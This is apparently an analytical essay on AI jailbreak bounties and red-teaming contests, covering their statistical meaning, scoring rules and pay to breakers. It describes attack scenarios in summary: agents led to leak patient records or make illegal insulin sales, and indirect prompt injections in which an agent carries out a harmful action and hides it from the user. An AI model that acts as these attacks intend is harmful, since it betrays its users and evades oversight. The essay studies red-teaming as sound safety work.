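When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, supports this with some qualifications. The safeguards tested were built on the same approach as the earlier classifiers but were meant to block help with cyberattacks, so the result can't be combined with the earlier results on weapons.

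Most of the work was done on Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, in a public contest run by Anthropic and Gray Swan. The model was behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, breakers had made about 100,000 attempts, and Anthropic estimates from that count that they spent "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks.

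A smaller private contest tested Fable 5 itself. It received 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak of any kind. This is much weaker evidence than the public result. Breakers in the public contest succeeded about twice in 100,000 attempts. If one private submission was roughly equivalent to one public attempt, the same rate would have produced an average of 0.04 successes in 2,000 submissions. A result of zero would therefore have been almost certain even if Fable 5 was no better protected than Opus 4.8.

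Anthropic itself lists several limits of these tests. Participants didn't have the access needed for highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them. The private contest was short, and Anthropic's screening of entrants reduced the number of attempts.

AISI worked under fewer of these restrictions, and a few red-teamers there got further in days than the public contest had in about 1,000 hours. They tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task. They had not reliably completed whole long tasks by release, so this wasn't a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's sense. AISI also cautioned against treating the time spent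 as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

Other specialists had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version. The firm found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. Anthropic said in the system card that it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, not to be perfectly robust. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed a jailbreak soon after the release and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

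### What a run of failed attempts can prove

A clean round does put a limit on how easy a safeguard is to break. Suppose that breakers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, written λ, per hour of work, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in H hours is then e^(−λH). To get an upper bound on the rate, find the value of λ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

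e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/H ≈ 3/H

When testers find no universal jailbreak in H hours, statisticians take 3/H as a 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery, because any higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of finding none. The bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours for the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing, one per 579 hours for the production system's 1,736 hours, and one per 333 hours for the thousand hours before Fable 5.

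If breakers could find a weakness in the prototype once every 100 hours on average, the chance of 3,000 clean hours would have been e^(−30), or effectively zero, so the result rules out weaknesses that easy to find. Before classifiers like these, anyone could find a working universal jailbreak for most models with an internet search, so the clean rounds are evidence of progress.

The bound is less reassuring for a product that many people can attack. The prototype result is compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and at that rate 100,000 hours of attacks by the public would produce about a hundred. Even one may do harm if its finder shares it.

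The same arithmetic shows that the first two rounds are weak evidence of which system was stronger. Breakers found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of the demo. If the prototype had been as easy to break, it would still have had about a 44% chance of going 3,000 hours without one. Using the higher estimate of 4,720 hours for the prototype, the chance would have been about 28%.

All of this assumes a constant rate, which is clearly wrong. In the demo, the four winning entries took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to the safeguards report. Breakers seem to develop a method over days, so they have almost no chance of succeeding in the first hours. If a thousand people each gave up after an hour, they would add 1,000 hours without a successful jailbreak but barely test the system. In the prototype round, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours, or about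 26 hours each, which is less than the fastest demo winner needed. The systems were different, but the average participant may have stopped too soon.

Skill was just as uneven. Four entries produced every complete pass in the demo, and at 50 hours each they took about 200 hours, roughly a twentieth of the total work. If only a twentieth of the prototype's 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, H is 150 and the bound becomes one per 50 hours of capable work. Nobody knows the real fraction. Someone planning a serious attack would presumably be closer to the skilled end than to the average, or would try to hire someone who was.

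The bound covers only the breaks that the developer recognises, so it depends on the grading. If the grader misses half of all real universal jailbreaks, the true bound doubles, from one per 1,000 hours to one per 500 for the prototype. After the demo, Anthropic checked its grader in a way that outsiders could not repeat and found that only 0.26% of submissions would have come out differently, although the grader had refused to mark about a tenth of the submissions on one question.

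The definition of success probably matters more than grading errors. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that a universal jailbreak works on "a majority of target queries", but they report one only when it works on all eight. Under the footnote's definition, an attack that gets six or seven answers would be universal. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system could then count, which would change the headline result from no universal jailbreaks to one. The nine prototype reports that passed on more than six questions out of ten could also qualify.

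A looser definition would also count some poor jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and they believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Jailbroken answers in the demo also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model's, though they scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions. Anthropic concedes that participants had little reason to improve an answer after it passed. The grading could therefore make a safeguard look stronger or weaker than it is, and outsiders would need the questions and answers to tell which.

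The bound is weaker still because not every logged hour was an hour of serious work. For the production system, the researchers counted in full any five-minute period in which a person was active at all. They also excluded from their query totals anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries blocked by the classifiers, because some people may have joined for the free access to Claude. Someone who expects to earn nothing has little reason to spend 50 hours on an attack. Someone who succeeds may keep the method secret or sell it, and Anthropic says it watches black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

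A better test would count the hours of people who have broken a comparable safeguard before, and would let them use automated tools. Anthropic and AISI have moved some way towards this with Fable 5. For the public bounties, 3/H is better read as a bound on what those participants could do under those rules.

### Who gets something for the unsuccessful hours

Anthropic uses failed jailbreak attempts as evidence for its safeguards. In the safeguards report, it cited the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak as part of its case that the new protections met its own standard for release, but warned that the deployed classifiers were smaller and might be less robust. It also cites hours without a universal jailbreak in its accounts of the production system and of Fable 5.

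Anthropic also used the attempts, including many that had failed, to build and test a better filter. It took about 16,000 prompts from the prototype round, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half then fell from 11% to 0.53%.

In the demo, the winners received money and had their names published, while the other participants received only a collective thank-you. The prototype round paid for partial success as well. Anthropic later cut the rewards for attacks that work on fewer questions and raised them for universal jailbreaks. This makes sense if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but it means that more of the work behind a test that finds none is likely to earn little or nothing.

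A breaker who spends 40 hours failing to break a classifier has produced a small piece of evidence that it is robust. Anthropic's claim of robustness depends on such evidence, but the company publishes it only as part of a total, as a fact about its product, so the breaker can't point to those hours as their own work. Scientists, by contrast, can publish a null result under their own names.

In one case, Anthropic has started paying participants by the hour, whether or not they succeed. It continued the private Fable 5 contest as paid red-teaming because the task was so hard and it wanted to keep participants engaged. Anthropic has not said that it will name them.

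## How public arenas score, rank and pay breakers

Gray Swan's Arena makes public much of what the private bounties keep secret, including how it awards points, how it divides the prize money and who finished where. Almost any adult can enter, though Gray Swan bars people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba from taking part, and its own staff from winning prizes. A score that covers thousands of people has to be simple, so it can miss much of what makes one break more useful than another.

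The best-documented contest is the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and paid $171,800. Gray Swan offered $6,000 or $7,000 in some smaller contests on single topics, such as getting models to write harmful code.

### What counts as a break

Gray Swan gives breakers a list of target behaviours, which are specific things a model must not do. In the 2025 challenge, breakers attacked AI agents, meaning models with simulated tools that let them look up records or buy things. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the breaker had to make it reveal another patient's details. In another, the agent sold insulin, and the breaker had to make it sell 1,250 vials at ten times the legal maximum price. Gray Swan released the challenge's 44 target behaviours in four weekly waves.

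The challenge included 22 models (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Gray Swan hid their identities behind code names such as Polaris and Vega, and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify one. Anonymity let developers enter unreleased models. It also made it harder for breakers to target a company they disliked or start with a model they knew to be weak.

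A panel of AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, so breakers could correct an attack and try again. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could ask for a human review. According to Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a break that won on appeal kept its original submission time, so a slow review did not make anyone lose a prize for speed. The page lists experts from both the British and American government institutes as judges, but UK AISI handled all the manual appeals. The US AI Safety Institute joined only on 2 April (Gray Swan, 2025), four days before the contest ended.

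A breaker who disputes a grade in a private biology bounty can appeal only to the developer whose safeguard is being tested. In the Arena, the reviewer worked for AISI, a public body that sold no model but was also the contest's main sponsor. Gray Swan could also publish its judging criteria, which is much easier when the forbidden act is a simulated insulin sale than when it is a good answer about a pathogen.

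Participants could score only once for getting a given model to produce a given behaviour, so finding a second way to do it scored nothing. Two people could both score with the same attack, and one person could reuse an attack on every model where it worked. Gray Swan therefore never had to judge whether a break was novel, whereas Anthropic makes that judgement and its breakers cannot check it. Participants could hold only one account, had to write their attacks by hand without scripts or bots, and could not share them during the contest.

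### Where the $171,800 went

| Prize | Pool | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Total breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two waves ($21,000), the top 60 in the third ($20,000) and the top 100 overall ($45,000) |
| Quantity | $45,000 | Everyone with a counted break, in proportion to how many they had |
| First to finish a model | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break one model on all of a wave's behaviours |
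| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most |
| First-time breakers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to score a break |

Half the money went to participants ranked by how many different breaks they found, so they could climb further only by moving on to another behaviour or model. Each wave had separate prizes, so someone who joined in the third week could still win one.

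For the quantity prize, Gray Swan set aside $15,000 for the first two waves together and $15,000 for each later wave, and split each pool equally among the eligible breaks. In its example, 3,000 breaks in the first two waves would have earned $5 each. It counted only the first 15,000 breaks for each pool, so each of those earned at least $1. The contest produced about 62,000 breaks, so at least 17,000 earned nothing from the quantity prize.

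Speed mattered in several ways. The $300 bounties went to whoever finished a model first, newcomers raced for 50 places, and speed also settled ties. The bounties did require some depth, because a breaker who completed eight of a wave's nine behaviours but not the ninth received no bounty.

An over-refusal is a harmless request that a model wrongly turns down. Paying for these gave developers evidence of excessive caution, which matters because a model that refused every request would rank first in any test of robustness. Gray Swan required each person's over-refusals to be "meaningfully distinct from each other", regardless of model or behaviour, but set no such condition for breaks.

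Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people in all, and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews. Rank and income did not match closely, even among the top six, listed here by what they earned:

| Screen name | Total winnings (rounded) | Part of it paid for overall rank | Final rank | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clovis Mint | $9,262 | $1,250 | 4th | 924 |
| zardav | $7,332 | $2,000 | 1st | 924 |
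| Bob1 | $6,740 | $1,500 | 3rd | 924 |
| P1njec70r | $6,436 | $500 | 6th | 910 |
| Wyatt Walls | $5,914 | $1,750 | 2nd | 924 |
| Strigiformes | $3,659 | $1,000 | 5th | 924 |

Clovis Mint came fourth but earned the most. Strigiformes had the same number of breaks and earned less than half as much. The gap must come from prizes not based on the total number of breaks, probably mostly those for the earliest breaks in each wave.

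### What the 2025 challenge found

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and got each of the 22 models to perform all 44 behaviours. The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.47% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou put the overall rate at one violation in 25 chats. The figures in Gray Swan's published table give a rate of one in 29.

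Zou argues for live contests because the usual tests are static. They use a fixed list of behaviours and attacks that do not adapt to the defence, so a model can do well on them and still be easy to break. The challenge was partly meant to collect material for a better test. Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700. The limit allowed at most 4,840, so most of the other 57,000 or so would have been left out however good they were.

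### The indirect prompt injection contest

A contest in late 2025 tested only indirect prompt injection, which had been the more successful kind of attack in the earlier challenge. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models across 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use online tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

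The definition of a break was stricter this time. The agent had to carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user an answer that concealed it. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The attack passed only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

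Breakers could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at a rate of 0.5% per attempt, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. In the two main waves, breakers got past Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and past Gemini in all 37.

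These rates probably overstate the danger of a single attack in ordinary use. Breakers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the contest tested the models alone. But Dziemian (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, and at that volume even 0.5% is a lot.

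*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the contest by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), emphasises that models differed sharply in how often they failed and that the more capable ones were not uniformly safer. It recommends contests for much the same reason as Zou, that real attackers keep adapting to each defence. CAISI helped design the analysis, three of its staff co-wrote the contest paper, and it receives the attack data, so its account is not an outside review. It plans to use the data to improve its own tests, which explains why a government body would want such contests.

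### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times since, and on 20 October 2026 it relaunched its platform. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunch came with a contest called IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios every week until 2 November. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's report on its own model, describes IPI Black as a three-week contest against production agents, meaning complete systems of the kind customers use. Beam was one of the targets. Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no results on 3 November, when the contest was probably still running.

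Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking models. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work by the company. The relaunched platform therefore offers training certificates and permanent exercises for beginners, and strong performers can move on to paid testing. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, where participants sign NDAs.

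Kahn reports that a human participant must direct every AI agent in the contest, and that Gray Swan bans anyone who lets one run unattended. The 2025 rule was stricter and required people to write every attack by hand. OpenAI has since tested an automated attacker called GPT-Red on a replica of the 2025 injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI made this comparison itself, and the people may have had less time, because Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the original contest's two main waves. Even so, the wide gap suggests that ranking people who work by hand no longer identifies the best available attackers.

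### What a leaderboard measures

The top five people on the 2025 leaderboard all finished on exactly 924 breaks. That is 21 times 44, so some time before the contest ended they had almost certainly broken every combination of model and behaviour that counted. Only speed separated them, so their order shows who finished first but not who would have got furthest on a harder set of targets.

Lower down, the number of breaks probably reflects hours as much as skill. In the injection contest, breaks of each model rose roughly in line with attempts and never levelled off. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. One would expect this if success mostly followed effort, though skilled people also have more reason to keep going.

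A common worry is that paying for volume favours many similar breaks over one deep finding. Dziemian and colleagues searched the injection contest's successful attacks for nearly identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Under the 2025 scoring rule, that person could have collected up to 63 points for essentially one idea.

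The single idea behind the 63 breaks was arguably the most important discovery in the contest, because it exposed a weakness that models from several companies shared. Counting breaks rewarded how widely the idea applied, but someone who worked out 63 unrelated tricks would have received the same score. Sponsors can distinguish the two cases because they see the attacks, but readers of the public leaderboard can't.

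A breaker who spends a month on a single hard target does badly under this system. In 2025, that person would have earned one point and a few dollars, well below Gray Swan's $100 minimum payout. Breaking the strongest model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took an average of 68 attempts, compared with 15 for the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, but each break scored one point. Anyone who could not hope to finish the whole list therefore did best to concentrate on the weakest models.

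Developers learn much more from attacks that break models that are harder to break. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the other models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A scoring system could give more points for harder breaks. Microsoft and two European research institutes gave more points for harder levels in the prompt injection contest they ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Gray Swan's $300 bounties for finishing a model provided some extra reward for hard breaks, but only to the first person to finish each model.

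An attack also had to succeed only once to earn a point. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model, so some breaks on the leaderboard depended heavily on luck. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes such cases by requiring an injection to work at least half the time. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but say the contest's size made it impractical to test every attack more than once.

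The 2025 rules only partly support Gray Swan's claim to developers, in *Test Safety at Scale*, that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". The limit of one point per model and behaviour stopped people from scoring repeatedly with a single weakness, and new behaviours each week forced them to keep working, but neither measure required a new method. A general attack may even benefit from new behaviours, because each one is another place to use it. The simplest fix would be to extend the distinctness rule for over-refusals to some of the prizes for breaks. Someone would then have to judge how different two attacks are, which would be slow with 62,000 breaks and would invite disputes.

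The sponsors' influence is harder to correct through scoring. Gray Swan designs challenges for particular models and risks, and a breaker earns nothing for making an agent do something harmful that the challenge doesn't list. Anthropic proposed the injection contest and advised on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. After the 2025 challenge, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so the people who broke them can't say whose models they were.

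Sponsors mainly influence which questions breakers are paid to answer, and there is little sign that they skewed the results. Anthropic's models did well in the contest it had proposed, but breakers did not know which models were Anthropic's, and Gray Swan shuffled the names separately for each participant. Most models also drew a similar number of attackers. Meta's entry was not among the strongest. Both contests included models from companies that had not sponsored them, such as Cohere and Mistral in 2025 and DeepSeek in the later contest.

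The developers that sponsored the 2025 challenge also received the full dataset of attacks afterwards, and Gray Swan's terms give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use every entry for any purpose. In the 2025 rules, Gray Swan assured participants that it did not train its own defences on their attacks. Forbes has since reported, in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, that the company uses Arena data to train two of its products, an automated attacker and a filter. The assurance may have covered only that contest, or the policy may have changed.

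Late in 2026, Gray Swan made its model rankings somewhat more independent of its sponsors by launching a public tracker of AI risks, which it says it funds itself and whose findings it says it controls. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. A model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks released with the tracker. The large prizes for breakers still come from companies whose models are among the targets.

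## What the money is worth to a breaker

Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge paid out $171,800, or about $86 for each of its nearly 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 62,000 successful breaks, which works out to $2.77 per break. These averages help in comparing programmes, but hardly anyone receives the average because a few people win most of the money.

### Average pay

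The averages below are simple arithmetic from published totals. None of the organisers published them.

| Programme | Money | Per participant | Per result | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype round, 2024 | $95,000 | $519 (183 active people) | $841 per report | $20 |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | $55,000 | $162 (339 people) | $13,750 per complete entry | $15 |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | $86 (nearly 2,000 people) | $2.77 per break | Hours not published |
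| Gray Swan's injection contest, late 2025 | $40,000 | $86 (464 people) | $4.63 per successful attack | Hours not published |

The hourly figures are rough. Anthropic's total of 3,700 hours for the demo may leave out work on the last day, and including that work would bring the average below $15. Pay for the prototype round could have been anywhere from $13 to $29 an hour, given the researchers' range of hours.

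Participants in Anthropic's demo got through about 81 chats an hour. At that pace, the 1.8 million attempts in the agent challenge would have taken about 22,000 hours, and the prize money would come to just under $8 an hour. This is a guess, and the true figure may well be lower because attacking an agent may take longer than chatting with a model.

The payouts were very uneven. Gray Swan paid 161 people, so more than nine in ten participants received nothing. The six highest-ranked people won a total of $39,343, or 23% of the money. The other 155 winners received an average of $855, and some of them may have won only the $100 prize for newcomers.

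Pay in the demo was even more uneven. Four entries shared the $55,000 and took an average of 50 hours each, so the winners earned about $275 an hour. Everyone else spent a combined 3,500 hours and earned nothing. An undated list of the top winners on Gray Swan's platform shows three people with earnings of $10,870, $10,665 and $9,516. Those sums are good money for a hobby but would not replace a full-time job in most rich countries.

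### First finder or every finder

Averages cover what a programme has already paid, but a breaker deciding whether to enter needs to know what an hour of work is likely to earn. That depends heavily on whether the developer pays everyone who succeeds or only the first. OpenAI's main prize in 2025 went only to the first to succeed.

Suppose N equally skilled people each work T hours on a safeguard, and each finds universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e^(−NrT). If the developer pays a prize B to the first finder only, everyone has the same chance of being first, so each person can expect

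B(1 − e^(−NrT))/N

If the developer pays every finder, rivals make no difference, and each person can expect B(1 − e^(−rT)).

Take a prize of $25,000, 40 hours of work each, and a hard target on which one person would need 10,000 hours on average:

| | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone succeeds | 18% | 86% |
| Expected pay per person, first finder only | $91 | $43 |
| Expected pay per person, every finder | $100 | $100 |
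| Developer's expected cost, first finder only | $4,532 | $21,617 |
| Developer's expected cost, every finder | $4,990 | $49,900 |

With 50 people, the choice of rule hardly matters because there is unlikely to be more than one success. With 500, the first-finder rule cuts each person's expected pay by more than half, to about $1.08 an hour. The developer gets up to 20,000 hours of testing and owes at most $25,000.

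The pay is low under both rules because universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In Anthropic's demo, participants found about one per 3,700 hours of work. At that rate, paying every finder $25,000 would work out to just under $7 an hour.

The gap between the two rules comes entirely from the hours people work after someone else has won. If the developer announced the win at once and everyone stopped, the average person in the 500-person race would work about 17 hours. The expected $43 would then come to $2.50 an hour, the same as when the developer pays every finder. So a developer can remove much of the harm to breakers by promptly telling them that someone has won. Some harm would remain, because real breakers build up a method over days, and someone who stops after 17 hours may lose work that was about to succeed.

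Skilled breakers do much better. Suppose one of the 500 is a hundred times as fast as the rest and needs only 100 hours on average. Under the first-finder rule, this person can expect about $3,800, or $95 an hour, but still has an 85% chance of earning nothing. If the developer paid every finder, this person could expect about $8,200, and the chance of earning nothing would fall to 67%. The people a developer most wants to attract therefore lose the most money under the first-finder rule.

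Anthropic's standing bounty falls between paying only the first finder and paying every finder, because it pays for each novel universal jailbreak. Suppose a safeguard has K distinct weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and Anthropic pays the first person to report each one. Each participant can then expect KB(1 − e^(−NrT/K))/N. With one weakness, this is the same as the first-finder rule. With five weaknesses and 500 people, it comes to $82, and with many weaknesses it approaches the $100 each participant could expect if every finder were paid. Breakers can't know K, and Anthropic in effect sets it by deciding when two methods are the same.

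These calculations assume that people work independently, succeed at a constant rate and, unless stated otherwise, are equally skilled. They also assume that the developer accepts every valid jailbreak. If it rejected half of them, expected pay under the every-finder rule would halve.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of entrants, although a bigger prize should attract more people. Doubling the prize to $50,000 would double expected pay in the 500-person race from $43 to $86. But if the number of entrants also doubled, each person could expect only $49. OpenAI, which doubled its reward in 2026, can limit the number of entrants because it chooses who takes part. In an open contest, where anyone can enter, most of the benefit of a larger prize may go to the sponsor as extra testing.

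### Why people take part

The pay is too low and uncertain to be the only reason people do the work. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted the public to understand that a clever opponent could break OpenAI's controls immediately.

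Participants also talked about money and careers. Some worked on company red teams, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned the social credit they got for adding something useful to the discussion or for a post that drew a lot of attention.

Nobody offered jailbreak bounties at the time, so the interviews can't show how breakers respond to them. Inie and colleagues also began with the people most active in public discussion and asked them to suggest others. Someone who would only do this work for pay, and preferred to keep quiet about it, was unlikely to be in the sample.

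The participants' comments about their time are probably more useful for judging today's bounties. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. Every winner of Anthropic's demo needed at least 33 hours. People broke the chatbots of 2022 out of curiosity, but fewer will spend a working week on questions about chemical weapons for fun. Some will try without a prize, at least for a while, since people attacked the demo for two days before Anthropic offered one.

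People who hunt ordinary software bugs care more about money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters between May and December 2019 to list everything that influenced whether and where they took part. They then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. They recruited for the rating survey mostly by contacting hunters who had published a bug report in the first half of 2020.

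Each hunter rated the factors on a seven-point scale. A step from "moderately" to "very" important may not be the same size as a step from "very" to "extremely", so the researchers used only which of two factors a hunter had rated higher, instead of averaging the ratings. From these comparisons they estimated a worth π for each factor, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is π_j/(π_j + π_k). Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was one of the least important, which surprised the researchers.

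The two studies' findings differ partly because they asked different people. Inie and colleagues studied people who were already breaking models for free, while Akgul and colleagues studied people who had chosen to work for bounties. The bounty hunters also had public bug reports to their names, and may have cared less about reputation because they already had some. A hunter's reputation is largely their standing on a platform, so the result is weak evidence of how much breakers would value a publication. Neither study covers people in the private biology bounties, who may have different motives.

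Akgul and colleagues also found that hunters' largest problem was poor communication, including slow replies and disputes over how serious a bug was. Hunters liked choosing when to work but found the uncertainty stressful. Both problems are probably worse in jailbreak bounties, since the grading is secret and even a skilled person can work for weeks without a result.

### The dispute over the demo's data

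Some breakers want something other than money. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous breaker known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release, fell out with Anthropic over this during the February 2025 demo. On the first day, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported an interface fault that let participants, including Pliny, advance through the levels without breaking the model.

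Pliny gave his account ten months later in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). He said he was about four levels in when the fault took him to the end, and that he then explained publicly what had happened. Anthropic fixed the fault, announced that there was no winner yet, and invited people to keep trying. Pliny, back at the first level, asked what he would gain by starting again and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free".

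According to Pliny, he refused to go on unless Anthropic agreed. On 5 February Anthropic announced its two cash prizes, worth a total of $30,000, but made no promise about the data, and he sat the contest out. He believes the prizes were a response to the complaints. The timing makes this plausible, though Anthropic gives no reason for adding the prizes. VentureBeat's report supports his story about the fault, but the rest is his own account.

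Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted data from the demo to improve the classifiers before using them in its products, and afterwards it thanked participants for "invaluable data". Both sides thought the attacks were valuable but disagreed about who should have them. Pliny argues that a company doesn't have enough researchers to explore a model's weaknesses alone, and that people who do the work together should at least be able to see the results. He would accept a delay before release.

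The data included attacks that had drawn out detailed answers about chemical weapons, and Anthropic was planning to deploy similar filters, so a full release would have helped anyone trying to break those filters. This is a good reason to keep the successful attacks private, but a weaker reason to withhold the many thousands of failed ones, which would still have been useful to researchers. Some of the failed attacks might need only a small change to work, though, so they would need checking before release.

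Gray Swan's injection contest is an example of a partial release. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running their test without the attacks, and separately released some of the attacks on open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). They offer to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks for researchers who ask. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. Breakers still get much less than the sponsors. These attacks are also less dangerous to publish than a method for getting chemical weapons advice, so Anthropic would have had to hold back more.

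Pliny says that he later worked with HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking contest, on the condition that the data from his part be open, and that the organisers kept to this. Latent Space's notes to the episode describe BT6, the hacker collective he leads, as uninterested in work whose data it can't release. But John V, who helps run BT6, said in the episode that the group pushes for open data, though it will accept a contract that forbids it if the alternative is missing the chance to test the newest technology. Early access to a model is therefore also a reward, at least for people at the top of the field.

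### Prizes, fees and hourly pay

Before the bounties, developers got much of this work for free. Inie and colleagues describe how breakers' public posts became a resource for model developers, who urgently needed help finding gaps in their safeguards. Bounties are an improvement, even if they pay only a few of these people.

Prize money can also bring in people with no background in security. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a contest with a $100,000 prize pool, and promised that "anyone who can type" could play. For the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* reserved 50 newcomer prizes for people who had never scored in a live competition. Reserved prizes probably do more for beginners than a large first prize, which they have almost no chance of winning.

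Prizes move the risk of failure from the company to the breaker. A company that hires a security firm pays for its time whether or not the firm finds anything. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, if every participant had worked for a month and failed, OpenAI would have had good evidence that its safeguards worked and owed nothing. This risk matters little to someone who enjoys an evening in an arena, but a lot more when the task takes a working week and the breaker has rent to pay.

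Platforms also encourage unpaid work with the prospect of a career. Gray Swan sets new practice challenges every week in its *Proving Ground* and promises a track record that "gets you hired for high-paying security engagements". At one point it listed the practice arena with no prize money available. The promise has some basis, since the agent challenge led to fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. A job would be worth far more than any prize in the contest, but only the top ten of nearly 2,000 participants won interviews, and an interview doesn't guarantee a job.

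Hourly contracts are the most direct remedy. Anthropic has moved one private contest, on Claude Fable 5, to paid red-teaming. In the demo, it could have paid every participant about $15 an hour for the same $55,000, but it had no reliable way to check the hours of 339 strangers, and some would have left a chat open to collect pay without working. Hourly contracts require the developer to vet participants, which limits the open entry that makes contests attractive. They also give breakers less reason to finish, unless the developer adds a bonus for success.

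A participation fee plus a prize would partly address this. In the 50-person example, the developer could pay each person $10 an hour for up to 40 hours, or $20,000 in total, and keep the $25,000 prize for the first finder. Its expected total cost would be about $24,500, slightly less than the prize it had agreed to risk, although a success would raise the total to $45,000. Each breaker who worked the full 40 hours would get a certain $400 and still have a 1-in-276 chance of winning $25,000. With 500 people, the fees alone would cost $200,000, so paying them suits an invited group much better than an arena.

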